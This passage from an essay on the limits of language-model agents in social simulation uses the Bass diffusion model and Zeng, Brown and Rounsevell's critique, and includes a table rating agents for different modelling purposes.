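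A second objection would remain even if models stopped hallucinating. Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, argue that a model is useful because it leaves things out, and that language-model agents bring too much back in. They use the Bass model, a standard account of how new products spread. If $F(t)$ is the share of people who already have the product, the share who adopt it next is

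$$f(t) = \bigl[p + qF(t)\bigr]\bigl[1 - F(t)\bigr]$$

where $p$ is the influence of advertising and $q$ the influence of other people. With $p = 0.01$ and $q = 0.15$, 1% of the population adopts in the first year. Once half have adopted, the figure is $(0.01 + 0.075) \times 0.5$, or 4.25% a year. A researcher who wants to know how much word of mouth matters can change $q$ and run the model again.

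They then imagine replacing the formula with 100 conversing agents, including an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. One short conversation has to represent a year of contact. If the agents chat freely, most of the text is irrelevant, but if the prompt keeps them on the subject, the researcher is partly scripting the result. A rule that makes them buy after six advertisements would make the conversations pointless. Stony has to change his mind slowly over the years, but he might give in at once if Novy "reminds" him of a demonstration that never took place. At the end, the researcher has a curve and a lot of dialogue, but no equivalent of $q$ to adjust.

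This thought experiment overstates one difficulty. Zeng and colleagues say that systematic experiments become almost impossible, but researchers have already run some, including the robustness audits that changed one feature of a simulated social network at a time. Such experiments can show that a feature has an effect, but they are less good at showing why the agents responded to it, so the objection still matters to anyone who wants an explanation.

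Much of the disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind. Zeng and colleagues do not want to abandon language-model agents, and they rate the agents separately for seven modelling purposes. The table gives four of their ratings, with a suggested check for each purpose.

| Purpose | Their rating | A suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting what a system will do | Mixed; better for individuals in well-defined situations | Forecast events that happen after the model's training |
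| Explaining why something happens | Weak | Change the supposed cause in the real world and in the simulation, and compare the effects |
| Describing behaviour | Moderate; better for individuals than for whole systems | Compare with recordings of real people |
| Helping a group learn together | Mixed; promising for training and role play | See whether participants do better in a real exercise |

A Harbour Party agent that helps a trainee journalist practise interviews therefore needs to resemble a politician in the ways that matter for practice, such as dodging questions about cost. It hardly matters whether its €400 million figure is correct, as long as the trainee knows it is invented. If a newspaper used the same agent to predict the party's budget, the figure would need support from evidence about the real party.

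Participants can also learn the wrong lesson if they misunderstand what they are reacting to. In Zeng and colleagues' study of different perspectives, a person took the researcher's place in a land-use simulation built on the earlier one. The user recommended technically sound policies, saw the other agents' competing demands win out, and reported feeling frustrated. The researchers compare this to real tensions between scientists and policymakers. But in the earlier simulation, the high-level body sometimes left the researcher's report out of its analysis. If that happened again, the user was learning about a software fault rather than politics. A teacher could find out from the logs, and would need to do so before discussing the exercise with a class.
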